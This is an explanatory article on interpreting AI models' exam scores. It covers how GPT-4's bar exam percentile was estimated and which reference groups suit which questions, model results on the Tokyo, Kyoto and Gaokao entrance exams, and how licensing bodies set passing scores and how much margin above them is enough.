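Martínez had no table of first-timers' scores, so he estimated their distribution. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe such a curve completely: the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. For a score x, the formula is:

Percentile among first-timers = 100 × Φ((x − μ) / σ)

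The part in the inner brackets is the number of standard deviations between the score and the mean. The function Φ converts that number into the share of the group with a lower score. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.DIST computes Φ.

For μ, Martínez doubled NCBE's average MBE score for first-timers, 143.8, to get 287.6, since the exam has two halves on the same scale. He had no published σ for the total, so he calculated it from New York's passing score, 266, and the share of first-timers who failed there. If 26 percent failed, for example, then on a normal curve 266 would be 0.64 standard deviations below the mean. That gap is 287.6 − 266 = 21.6 points, so σ would be 21.6 / 0.64, or about 34.

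A standard deviation of 34 points reproduces Martínez's result. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.306 standard deviations, above the mean for first-time test takers. In a normal distribution, Φ(0.306) = 0.62 of scores fall below that point, so GPT-4 outscored about 62 percent of first-time test takers.

To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, we have to cut off the curve at the passing score, c, and count only the people above it:

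Percentile among those who passed = 100 × [Φ((x − μ) / σ) − Φ((c − μ) / σ)] / [1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)]

For example, if 1,000 first-timers take the exam and the passing score is 270, about 302 fail and 698 pass. GPT-4's score beats 620 of the 1,000, including the 302 who failed. Among those who passed, it therefore beats 318 of 698, or just under 46 percent, close to the 45 in Martínez's results section.

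The 48th percentile in Martínez's abstract is probably left over from an earlier version. The working paper's abstract gives both that figure and a 63rd percentile among first-time takers, and a standard deviation of about 31 produces both. In the published paper, Martínez says he had estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data but later replaced that method.

The same formulas work for the written half, with a mean of 143.8 and a cut at 135. Martínez used the standard deviation of all July examinees' MBE scores as the standard deviation for this half. The Bar Examiner (2025) lists values between 16.9 and 17.9 for July sittings from 2021 to 2025. With the 2021 value of 17.8, GPT-4's score of 140 is at the 42nd percentile among first-timers and the 15th among those above the cut, as Martínez found.

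### How much the assumptions matter

Changing one input at a time shows how far the results for the whole exam depend on it.

| Calculation | Among first-timers | Among those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Score 298, μ = 287.6, σ = 34 | 62nd | 46th |
| Smaller spread, σ = 30 | 64th | 49th |
| Larger spread, σ = 36 | 61st | 44th |
| Average of July first-timers only, μ = 290.2 | 59th | 43rd |
| Score of 297, as Katz and colleagues report | 61st | 44th |

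The mean of 143.8 is the average for first-timers from both 2019 sittings, although Martínez describes his comparison as one with July first-timers. That group averaged 145.1, and doubling this gives a mean of 290.2, which lowers GPT-4 to the 59th percentile.

The σ of 34 is probably a little high. If each half has a standard deviation of s and the correlation between them is r, the total has a standard deviation of s × √(2 + 2r). With s = 17, the total reaches 34 only if the halves are perfectly correlated, which means everyone ranks the same on both. With s = 17.8, the correlation would have to be about 0.82 for the total to reach 34. But a smaller σ would raise GPT-4's percentile among first-timers by only a point or two, because 298 is close to their mean.

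Martínez makes two more assumptions about the written half. The first is that first-timers' written scores have the same average and spread as their MBE scores. NCBE scales each jurisdiction's written scores so that this is true of everyone who sits the exam there, but it isn't necessarily true of first-timers alone. The second is that everyone who scores below 135 on the written half fails, although a candidate with 130 on that half and 150 on the other passes comfortably with 280. Counting such people as having passed would raise GPT-4 somewhat above the 15th percentile. Martínez acknowledges this problem and argues that the errors on the two halves offset each other on average.

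Martínez supports the assumption of normality by noting that charts of MBE scores look roughly like a bell curve, but he had no published distribution of first-timers' total scores to check it against. Even with these doubts, the 90th percentile is wrong as a comparison with first-timers. With a σ of 34, first-timers would have to average about 254 for it to be right, which is 33 points below the average he used and below the passing score in every UBE state.

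### Small changes in score, large changes in rank

A single scaled point changes the percentile most near the mean, where scores are most crowded and the normal curve's height is about 0.4/σ. There, one scaled point moves the percentile by about 1.2 percentile points on the whole exam (σ = 34) and about 2.2 on either half (σ = 17.8). Two standard deviations above the mean, one scaled point on either half moves it by only 0.3 percentile points.

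Real charts are just as steep. In JD Advising's figures for February 2019, a candidate whose MBE score rises from 125 to 135 moves from the 32nd percentile to the 57th.

GPT-4's essays fell in this steep part of the curve, and their marks were the least certain part of its score because the researchers graded them without NCBE's procedure. Martínez calculated what would happen if the written half were scored nine points lower, a difference of only about a quarter of a mark on the six-point grading scale. GPT-4 would drop from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July examinees, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers. Its total would be 289, still a pass wherever 270 is enough.

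Prompting alone had an even larger effect on the multiple-choice half. Martínez first gave GPT-4 each question with only a request to answer it. He then used the best settings from his earlier runs and added sample questions with answers and explanations. He ran each version five times.

| | Plain request | Detailed prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 70.9% | 79.5% |
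| Approximate scaled score | 150 | 164 |
| Percentile among July examinees | 70th | 95th |
| Percentile among first-timers | 64th | 87th |
| Percentile among those who passed | 48th | 82nd |

The model and the human examinees were the same in both columns. A reader who saw only the last row could conclude that GPT-4 was slightly worse than a typical successful candidate, or that it beat four out of five of them. By contrast, Martínez found no significant effect from changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, or from switching between the two prompts Katz and colleagues had used.

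A sensible way to report a mid-range percentile is to convert the lowest and highest plausible scores to percentiles. If GPT-4's total could be off by five points either way, it lies between 293 and 303, or from the 56th to the 67th percentile among first-timers. "Somewhat above the average first-timer" describes that result better than "62nd percentile".

### Which group suits which question

The right reference group depends on what the reader wants to know, and a group that suits one question can give a misleading percentile for another.

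A percentile meant to show where a model would have ranked in a real sitting should compare it with everyone who took that sitting. The July figure is reasonable for this purpose, although people who fail and retake the exam appear in the data more than once. The February figure shows where the model would have ranked in February and has little other use.

First-time examinees are a suitable group for comparing a model with people who have just finished their legal training. Those who passed are the closest available group for comparing it with qualified lawyers. Martínez recommended both groups at a bar association event, according to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024). But no group of examinees can show how a model compares with experienced lawyers. Someone with twenty years in tax law might remember little of the property law on the exam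 and still give far better tax advice than a new graduate.

Even passing scores don't show the best that people can do. Martínez compared the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who can already run that fast has little reason to train for a faster time. Similarly, if 270 is enough for a licence, a law graduate has little reason to study for 330. A model that scores far above the passing mark is partly outscoring people who stopped preparing once they expected to pass.

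Almost any reference group works for tracking progress between models, as long as it stays the same. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile among first-time test takers, so GPT-4's 62nd is still a huge improvement. Someone who only wants to know whether a score meets the standard for a licence doesn't need a reference group.

Some comparisons use an average instead of a percentile. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average student on NCBE's online study platform in each of the seven MBE subjects. GPT-4 was ahead in five, including contracts, where it scored 88 percent to the students' 70. It was behind in constitutional law and torts. Comparing by subject gives more detail about strengths and weaknesses than a single rank, but people practising on a study platform may be less prepared or try less hard than they will on exam day.

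### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile estimate when Reuters asked them about Martínez's criticism for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when students may have been better prepared.

Using pre-pandemic results did lower GPT-4's percentile, but only slightly. The July MBE average fell from 141.1 in 2019 to between 140.3 and 140.5 from 2021 to 2023, and a fall of that size would raise GPT-4's percentile by about two points. Comparing GPT-4 with February examinees had a much larger effect in its favor, because the February 2019 average was more than seven points below the July average.

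Discarding high essay scores makes an estimate more cautious, but Martínez's main objection is to the group used for comparison. He reaches the 68th percentile with the full score of 298, so closing the gap would require a higher score. Neither reason explains why a group made up mostly of repeaters is the right comparison.

Both sides agreed that the lack of published score distributions made it difficult to convert scores to percentiles. Reuters noted that the researchers' draft was mainly about the total score and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. The published version also focuses on the total score and on the passing scores in different states, neither of which depends on the reference group. Most of the confusion came from the percentile claim that OpenAI and the press repeated, rather than from the paper's main result.

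### Percentiles as a common scale across exams

Percentiles are still useful for comparing results across exams. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on many exams, each with its own scale, and a reader can't compare 298 on the bar exam with a score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for applicants to graduate school. Percentiles convert both scores to the share of people GPT-4 outscored. They can also help a reader notice a result that looks out of place.

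By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, 40 above it on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), and 36 above it on the verbal part of the GRE. On GRE writing there was no gain. Martínez found the bar exam result startling partly because half of that exam is written, yet GPT-4 had not improved on GRE writing. He estimates the bar exam gain at about 60 points, which is still larger than the gains on the other three tests.

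The same percentile on two exams doesn't represent the same level of ability, because different groups of people take them. People who take the LSAT want to get into law school, while most people who take the bar exam have already graduated from one. Outscoring 60 percent of bar exam takers should therefore require more legal knowledge than outscoring 60 percent of LSAT takers. The two groups also have different incentives, because a higher LSAT score can get someone into a better law school.

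Percentiles also exaggerate score differences near the middle of a group. The number of standard deviations above or below the mean avoids this problem, since nine points on the written half equal half a standard deviation wherever they fall in the distribution. This measure still depends on the reference group, so it is safer to report it with the percentile and the scaled score than to rely on any one of them.

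### What a comparison with people should disclose

Exam boards test tens of thousands of people under the same rules, but many AI tests have no such group. Researchers then recruit people to take the test, such as expert virologists, and rank the model against them. The recruits' results are called a human baseline, and readers need to know much more about it than the final score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, sets out what developers should publish about a baseline:

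- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- how well they did, with a reason if the summary of their results differs from both the average and the measure used for the model
- how the test they took differed from the model's
- the conditions they worked under, including what resources they could use.

Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. They should also give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement, and describe how they obtained any expert judgements.

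A percentile computed from a small group is imprecise. For a random sample of n people, the standard error of a percentile p, written as a fraction, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near the 50th percentile, that is about 9 percentile points for 30 people and about 0.2 for the 46,959 people who took the MBE in July 2025. A larger group reduces only this random error. Even with a million people, the February chart would have been just as wrong for comparing GPT-4 with new graduates, because most of the test takers would still have been repeaters.

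We can use STREAM's questions to find gaps in the "top 10 percent" claim, although STREAM wasn't written for bar exams. OpenAI didn't state who the test takers were, how many took the exam or when they took it. The claim also left out differences in conditions, such as the researchers' decision to give GPT-4 the essay questions one part at a time.

Developers have been slow to adopt such rules. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details were included inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

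Human testing has had detailed standards for decades. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which call for developers to validate a test in the specific population that will take it. The paper finds no widely adopted equivalent for developing and validating AI benchmarks. Until there is one, readers should treat a percentile reported without a named group, a date and the test conditions as a rough claim about rank, and look for the underlying score.

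## Reading entrance exam results, where the cut-off is itself a rank

On a licensing exam, a reader who distrusts a percentile can still check whether the score reached the passing mark. When a university has a fixed number of places, the cut-off is itself a rank, because it is the score of the last applicant admitted. It depends on the number of places and the strength of that year's applicants. A claim that an AI model "would have been admitted" therefore means that it outranked enough of those applicants, even if the report gives only a score and a cut-off.

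### How places and applicants set the cut-off

Suppose a department has four places and eight applicants a year, and sets the same paper two years running.

| | Applicants' scores | Lowest score admitted | Result for a score of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 86, 81, 76, 72, 70, 66, 61, 58 | 72 | Admitted |
| Second year | 90, 87, 82, 78, 74, 69, 65, 60 | 78 | Rejected |

A model that scores 75 would finish fourth in the first year and displace the applicant who scored 72. In the second year, the same answers would put it fifth, and it would miss admission by one place.

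The cut-off also depends on how hard the paper is. If the second paper had been harder and everyone had scored ten points lower, the cut-off would have fallen to 68 and the same four people would have got in. A lower cut-off can result from a harder paper, weaker applicants or more places.

Real cut-offs move the same way. Applicants to the University of Tokyo choose one of six streams, each with its own cut-off. Their total score is out of 550, with 440 points from the university's own exam and 110 from the Common Test, a national exam held in January. The University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025) gives the official scores of admitted applicants.

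| Stream | Lowest admitted, 2024 | Lowest admitted, 2025 | Highest admitted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities I | 331.0 | 336.3 | 438.5 |
| Humanities II | 332.2 | 332.2 | 418.4 |
| Humanities III | 331.1 | 321.9 | 420.0 |
| Science I | 326.2 | 321.0 | 444.1 |
| Science II | 314.1 | 313.2 | 423.9 |
| Science III | 380.5 | 368.7 | 473.1 |

A claim that a model "passed the University of Tokyo exam" needs to specify the stream and the year, because the cut-off varies with both. A total of 375 was too low for Science III, the medical stream, in 2024 but high enough in 2025. The cut-off for Humanities I rose over the same period, so 333 was a pass in 2024 but a fail in 2025. In 2025, a total of 330 was enough for only three of the six streams.

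### ChatGPT at Tokyo and Kyoto

LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has tested OpenAI's models on the Tokyo exam every year since 2024. ChatGPT 4 failed in 2024 and a newer model, o1, passed in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT passes Japan top universities' entrance exams with highest scores* (2026). In 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking outscored every successful applicant on the Tokyo exam and in two faculties at Kyoto University.

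| Exam, 2026 | ChatGPT | Highest human score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, humanities (out of 550) | 452 | 434 | 18 |
| Tokyo, sciences (out of 550) | 503 | 453 | 50 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 | 37 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 | 78 |

Reports disagree about whether ChatGPT passed in 2025. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a LifePrompt official who said ChatGPT had been nowhere near a pass "last year", and gives its 2025 science mathematics score as 38 out of 120. The official also spoke of progress over two years, so "last year" may have meant 2024. It is also possible that o1 passed in some streams and not in others, since the 2025 cut-offs ranged from 313 to 369.

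LifePrompt gave ChatGPT the questions as images, and teachers from Kawai Juku, a large cram school, marked its written answers. Neither university graded ChatGPT's answers, whereas the human scores came from the university's own marking. ChatGPT's 18-point lead in humanities is about 4 percent of the 440 points on Tokyo's own exam, so slightly more generous marking could account for it. Generous marking is less likely to explain the 50-point lead in sciences. It is even less likely to explain the pass, because ChatGPT's score of 452 is about 116 points above the highest humanities cut-off of 2025.

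Toshin, a rival cram school, describes its own test in *【東進調査】2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026). It gave the Tokyo papers to three models as soon as each day's exam ended, so that answers circulating online couldn't help them. Its staff wrote reference answers and a marking scheme the same day. All three models scored above 80 percent in both humanities and sciences, while the usual cut-off is around 60 percent. Toshin uses the announcement to promote its AI courses, but its result supports LifePrompt's finding that current models pass easily.

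A different model came first in each test. In LifePrompt's test, GPT-5.2 scored 503 in sciences and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed in every stream. Toshin ranked Claude first, Gemini second and GPT-5.2 last, but it used newer versions of Claude and Gemini, which may explain much of the difference.

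But GPT-5.2's own score also seems to have differed between LifePrompt and Toshin. LifePrompt's humanities total of 452 includes roughly 107 points from the Common Test, which leaves about 345 out of 440, or 78 percent, for the university's own exam. Toshin gave the model at least 80 percent, or 352 points. The gap could come from the marking, Toshin supplying the questions as text with separate images, or variation between runs.

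### The Common Test and its human average

About 464,000 people sat the Common Test in 2026, according to the educational publisher Obunsha's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026). LifePrompt and the financial newspaper Nikkei gave 15 of its subjects to AI models. Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.4, against an estimated human average of 58.1. Bernama's *ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects* (2026) reports that the testers blocked access to search engines and that ChatGPT's worst subject was Japanese, at 90 percent.

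The human average is a poor benchmark for admission to the University of Tokyo. Applicants choose only some of the subjects, so the 58.1 average doesn't come from one group of people who all sat the same 15 papers. It also includes applicants to all kinds of institutions, since 813 universities and colleges use the results. For the subjects that Humanities I applicants usually take, Kawai Juku estimated that a score of 89 percent gave an even chance of admission. ChatGPT scored 97 percent on those subjects, which is nearly 39 points above the human average but only 8 above Kawai Juku's estimate.

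A low score can be good enough in one year and not in another. ChatGPT got 66 percent on the same subjects in 2024. The University of Tokyo can use the Common Test to screen out applicants before its own exam, but it didn't do so for Humanities I that year, so a person with 66 percent could have gone on to take that exam. In 2025 it did screen Humanities I applicants, and the lowest score to get through was 717 out of 1,000.

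Interpreting raw scores on the Common Test also requires that year's averages. In the interim figures in Obunsha's *2026年 共通テスト平均点［中間集計］* (2026), the human average in physics was 47.46, down 11.5 points from 2025 and the first below 50 in 37 years of the test and its predecessor. The chemistry average rose from below 50 to almost 60. A score of 55 was therefore above average in physics but below average in chemistry.

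### The Gaokao

China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, had 12.9 million registered candidates in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Provinces rank their candidates, and universities admit from the top down within their quotas. Yangcheng Evening News' *广东高考放榜，大模型"高考全科"测评* (2026) reports that the newspaper's education institute tested eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for the models' highest score on the physics track, 708 out of 750.

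The newspaper also ranked both models among the top scorers whose exact results Guangdong province withholds, though the province had no part in the test. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them, and followed the official marking rules as closely as they could. Each model had one attempt, with the same prompt and no corrections.

We can be less sure of the questions than of the marking. The institute pieced them together from several online versions and acknowledges that they may not match the real papers exactly. It couldn't get the full Guangdong geography paper, so it used one from Shandong that it considered similar. Geography counts only on the history track, so the substitution doesn't affect the two scores of 708. A bigger worry is that the institute used the models' web versions and doesn't say whether it turned off internet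 search. A model with search might have been able to find worked answers online by the time of the test.

A second test covered only Chinese, mathematics and English. Zhidongxi's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese. These are the outlet's results, not official grades, and Yuanbao can't be ranked against the candidates without a full Gaokao total, which requires more than three subjects.

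### When a model outranks everyone

Neither the percentile nor the cut-off can distinguish between two models that outscore every examinee, as with the highest scores on Step 2 CK. In Science III, GPT-5.2 scored 503 and Gemini scored 496, both above the highest human score and more than 100 points above the 2025 cut-off.

The models can still be compared by how many points they lost. In LifePrompt's science test, GPT-5.2 lost 47 points, Gemini lost 54 and the best human lost 97. On the Common Test, GPT-5.2 lost 3.1 of every 100 points and Gemini lost 8.6, nearly three times as many, although both scored far above the human average.

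Near the top of the scale, however, losing a few points may have little to do with ability. In the Gaokao test, Spark X2 lost two of the 17 points on the hardest mathematics question for using a symbol from university mathematics. The best essay, by Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, scored 57 out of 60, and one of the three lost points was for length. A school exam can reasonably penalize both, but neither deduction shows that a model reasoned badly. Readers should check why a model lost marks before treating a gap of two or three points as a difference in ability.

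A model can also earn a high total and still do badly in one subject. GPT-5.2 got 90 percent in English on the Tokyo exam but only 25 percent on essay-style questions in subjects such as world history, according to The Straits Times. Asia Business Daily gives 25 percent as the model's score for world history as a whole. The graders found that its answers showed knowledge of the material but connected the points poorly, and it lost some marks for exceeding the length limit. Gemini scored 80 percent in world history and ended with a higher humanities total.

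The University of Tokyo adds up the points, so good mathematics can make up for bad history. That suits an admissions office, which has to make one decision about each applicant. GPT-5.2 scored 452 in humanities, higher than every candidate it was compared with except Gemini, but that total would badly mislead someone who wanted help with a historical argument. Toshin found a related weakness in Japanese history, where the models tended to summarize the historical documents instead of explaining them in the terms the question required.

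A ranking of models by total score depends partly on which subjects the exam includes and how many points each one carries. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, tied for first on the Gaokao's physics track but came fifth on the history track, where Spark X2 was the only model above 700.

### Whether to rank people and AI together

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, objects to putting people and AI in the same competition, arguing that AI has an advantage because it excels at absorbing vast amounts of existing data. An 18-year-old who scores 453 has had a few years to prepare, so the score also reflects how well that person learns. A model's score of 503 doesn't support the same conclusion, because its training data may include far more worked problems than anyone could study.

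This is a good reason not to read "top of the list" as "the best student". It is a weaker objection to using the exam to compare models with each other or with last year's models, because those comparisons don't require a human rank.

Entrance exams are useful for this purpose because examiners write new papers every year. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, before the 2026 Common Test and Tokyo exam, so its original training data couldn't have included their questions. New papers are also hard to guess. Before the 2026 Gaokao, social media users in China asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to predict the essay topics, and VietNamNet's *Không AI nào đoán đúng đề Văn* (2026) reports that none of them got it right. Kurihara's objection still partly applies, since a model may have trained on decades of similar questions, but a new paper rules out simple recall of the answers.

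Comparisons between years need some care, because the exam may be easier in one year than in another. On the Humanities I subjects of the Common Test, ChatGPT's score rose from 66 percent in 2024 to 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026. An easier exam probably doesn't explain the last rise, because human averages fell overall in 2026, which Obunsha attributes to harder tests in several subjects, including Japanese and physics.

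The exams have less and less room to measure further progress, though this varies by subject. ChatGPT's score in Tokyo's science mathematics rose from 38 to the maximum of 120 in a year, so a better model can't score higher. In humanities, GPT-5.2 still lost 98 of the 550 points. Improvement there will depend heavily on essays, where a change of marker could be mistaken for a change in the model. Some of Kawai Juku's teachers graded the answers in both 2025 and 2026 and judged the written arguments much better in the second year. Their judgment is stronger evidence of progress than a comparison between two cram schools' marks.

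## How a passing score is set, and how to tell whether a model has reached it

A university's cut-off depends on how many places it has, whereas a licensing body has to decide how much a newly licensed person must know and then express that as a score. Many bodies do this by asking experienced practitioners to imagine a minimally competent candidate, someone just good enough to be licensed, and estimate how that person would do. To judge whether a model has reached the passing score, a reader needs the official figure in the exam's own units and some idea of how much the model's score would change on another set of questions.

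### The Angoff method

The best-known way to set a passing score is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. The American Board of Radiology (ABR) uses it for its exams. A panel of judges, usually people who practise or teach the profession, first agrees on what a minimally competent candidate can and can't do. Each judge then estimates, for every question, the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. Judges can make this easier by imagining 100 of these candidates and estimating how many would get the question right.

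Here is an invented exam with five items and three judges.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 3.40 | 2.80 | 3.40 | 3.20 |

Each judge's sum is the number of items that the judge expects the minimally competent candidate to answer correctly. The passing score is the average of the three sums, which is 3.2 out of 5, or 64 percent. A candidate would need four correct answers to reach it. On a 200-item exam of the same average difficulty, the passing score would be 128.

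The passing score depends on who the judges are. Judge B alone would have set it at 56 percent, and Judge A alone at 68. With only three judges who differ this much, the average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Real panels are larger, and the judges often discuss their estimates, look at how actual examinees did on the items and then estimate again. The licensing body usually makes the final decision on the passing score.

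Every estimate in the table is about a human candidate. Suppose a model gets item 1 wrong and items 2 to 5 right. Its score of four is a pass, because any four correct answers are enough. But it missed the item that nine out of ten borderline candidates would get right, and correctly answered the one that seven out of ten would miss. The judges had little reason to worry about this pattern, because few people know the hardest material without the easiest. So although the model passed, the judges' description of a borderline candidate may not fit it.

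### The Hofstee method

Angoff judges can set a passing score without considering how many people will fail. If they expect too much of the borderline candidate, they may fail half of a well-trained class. The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a compromise in which each judge names the lowest and highest acceptable passing scores and failure rates.

Suppose the judges' lowest and highest passing scores average 55 and 75 percent, and their lowest and highest failure rates average 5 and 25 percent. The examiners draw a straight line on a graph from a passing score of 55 percent and a failure rate of 25 percent to a passing score of 75 percent and a failure rate of 5 percent. After the exam, they plot the percentage of people who would fail at each possible passing score. The passing score is where this curve crosses the line.

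| Possible passing score | Failure rate on the judges' line | Actual failure rate, stronger group | Actual failure rate, weaker group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| 65% | 15% | 15% | 32% |
| 70% | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 75% | 5% | 40% | 61% |

The lines cross at 65 percent for the stronger group and 60 percent for the weaker one. A model that scores 62 percent would therefore fail if judged with the stronger group but pass with the weaker one, even with the same answers to the same questions. Because a pass under this method is partly norm-referenced, a claim that a model passed should include the date of the sitting.

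Some exam bodies don't want a candidate's result to depend on how strong the other candidates are. The European Patent Office's *Implementing provisions under Article 12 REE* (1993) reminded examiners that the exam for patent attorneys tests fitness to practise, and told them not to treat the pass mark as an average, since candidates are stronger in some years than in others.

### Whether a strong paper can make up for a weak one

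An exam with several papers also needs a rule for combining them. Under a compensatory rule, only the total or average counts, so a strong paper can offset a weak one. The Uniform Bar Examination works this way. Under a conjunctive rule, the candidate must pass every paper. EBCOG, the European body that examines obstetricians and gynaecologists, requires candidates to pass both papers in Part 1 of its exam, one on each subject (EBCOG, 2026).

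A model that scores 82 percent in obstetrics and 44 percent in gynaecology averages 63 percent. If the passing score is 50 percent, it would pass under a compensatory rule, which uses the average, but fail under a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass in each subject. You can't tell from an average alone whether a model with uneven results, such as GPT-5.2's on the Tokyo exam, would pass an exam with a conjunctive rule.

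The exams for European patent attorneys have used both a combined pass mark and a separate one for each part. On the pre-examination, which candidates had to pass before taking the main exam, examiners added together the marks for legal questions and claims analysis. The newer Paper F requires a pass in each part, according to Fillun's *About Paper F*, a blog page about the exam. The examination board can set the threshold anywhere between 50 and 75 percent. In one sitting it chose 35 out of 50 for the legal part and 33 out of 47 for claims analysis. A candidate with 45 legal marks and 27 for claims analysis would have failed Paper F, even though the total of 72 was above the pre-examination's pass mark of 70.

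Other rules fall between the two. An older European Patent Office rule let first-time candidates pass the main exam if they passed at least two of its four papers, failed none outright and scored at least 200 marks in total. A good result could therefore make up for a narrow fail but not for an outright one. The 2023 results in *Tutors' report on the EQE 2023 papers* (van Woudenberg) still include a grade between pass and fail, "COMP.FAIL", which about 10 percent of Paper D candidates received.

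Conjunctive rules also make a candidate more likely to fail through bad luck. If a candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing each of four papers, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Under a compensatory rule, an unlucky paper and a lucky one tend to cancel out. Some exams also fail a candidate for one grave error, whatever the total score.

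### How far above the passing score is far enough

ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 63 percent on the 120 official sample questions for Step 1 of the US medical exam, where the passing requirement is roughly 60 percent. Whether it would reach 60 percent on another set of similar questions depends on how much its score varies from set to set. The standard error measures this variation. It has the same formula as for a percentile, √(p(1 − p)/n), but p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

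With p = 0.63 and n = 120, the standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 120), or 4.4 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 54 to 72 percent. The passing requirement lies well inside that interval. The result is consistent with a model that would usually pass and with one that would usually fail, so it can't show that the model has met the requirement.

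| Number of items | 95% interval around a score of 63% | Score needed to put the whole interval at or above 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 54% to 72% | 68% |
| 280 | 57% to 69% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 60% to 66% | 63% |

Even a full-length Step 1 exam, which has 280 items, is too short to show that a model at 63 percent is reliably above 60 percent. That would take about 1,000 items. But if a model gets 82 of the 120 sample questions right, it is reasonable to claim that it would score at least 60 percent on questions like these.

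The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, so the interval covers only the uncertainty from which questions were drawn. Easier questions, contamination and generous marking can all raise a score without widening the interval. Asking the same 120 questions three times evens out changes in a model's answers from run to run, but the sample is still 120 questions, not 360.

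A human who scores 63 percent faces the same uncertainty but still passes, because exam bodies compare the passing score with the score the person actually got. xepc.eu's *CLR V C 2.6.4 Review of the marking of the EQE pre-examination* describes a patent pre-examination candidate who appealed against a mark of 68 and passed after a correction raised it to 70. The examiners had to decide on each candidate from one sitting, and didn't have to ask whether the same person would have reached 70 on a different paper.

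If a model scores 63 percent on a test with a passing requirement of 60, it has passed that test. People usually go further and claim that the model can pass the exam. That is a prediction about versions of the exam it hasn't seen, so the whole interval around its score matters.

GPT-4's bar exam pass is much safer, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual passing score. If errors had inflated the score by 20 points, GPT-4 would still pass, but its rank among first-time examinees would drop from the 62nd percentile to about the 39th. A reader can therefore accept the pass without knowing the exact score, as long as the likely errors are smaller than the margin.

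### Above the students' average, below the pass

In early 2026, eight models and 42 people preparing for the Thai bar exam answered the same three essay questions for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). Three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council wrote the questions and reference answers before anyone sat the test, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The students wrote by hand for up to three hours, without electronic aids. The researchers had the models' answers copied into the same kind of booklet and mixed with the students'. Each examiner marked one question for all 50 participants, without knowing that any were AI models.

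Each question carried 10 points, and the conventional pass for three questions is 15 out of 30.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
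| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Average of the models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| Average of the students | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

"AI outscores law students on the bar exam" and "the average AI model fails the bar exam" would both be accurate headlines about these results. The first compares the models' average of 13.12 with the students' average, and the second compares it with the passing score. Readers couldn't learn much about any particular model from either headline, since the models' totals range from 8 to 20.

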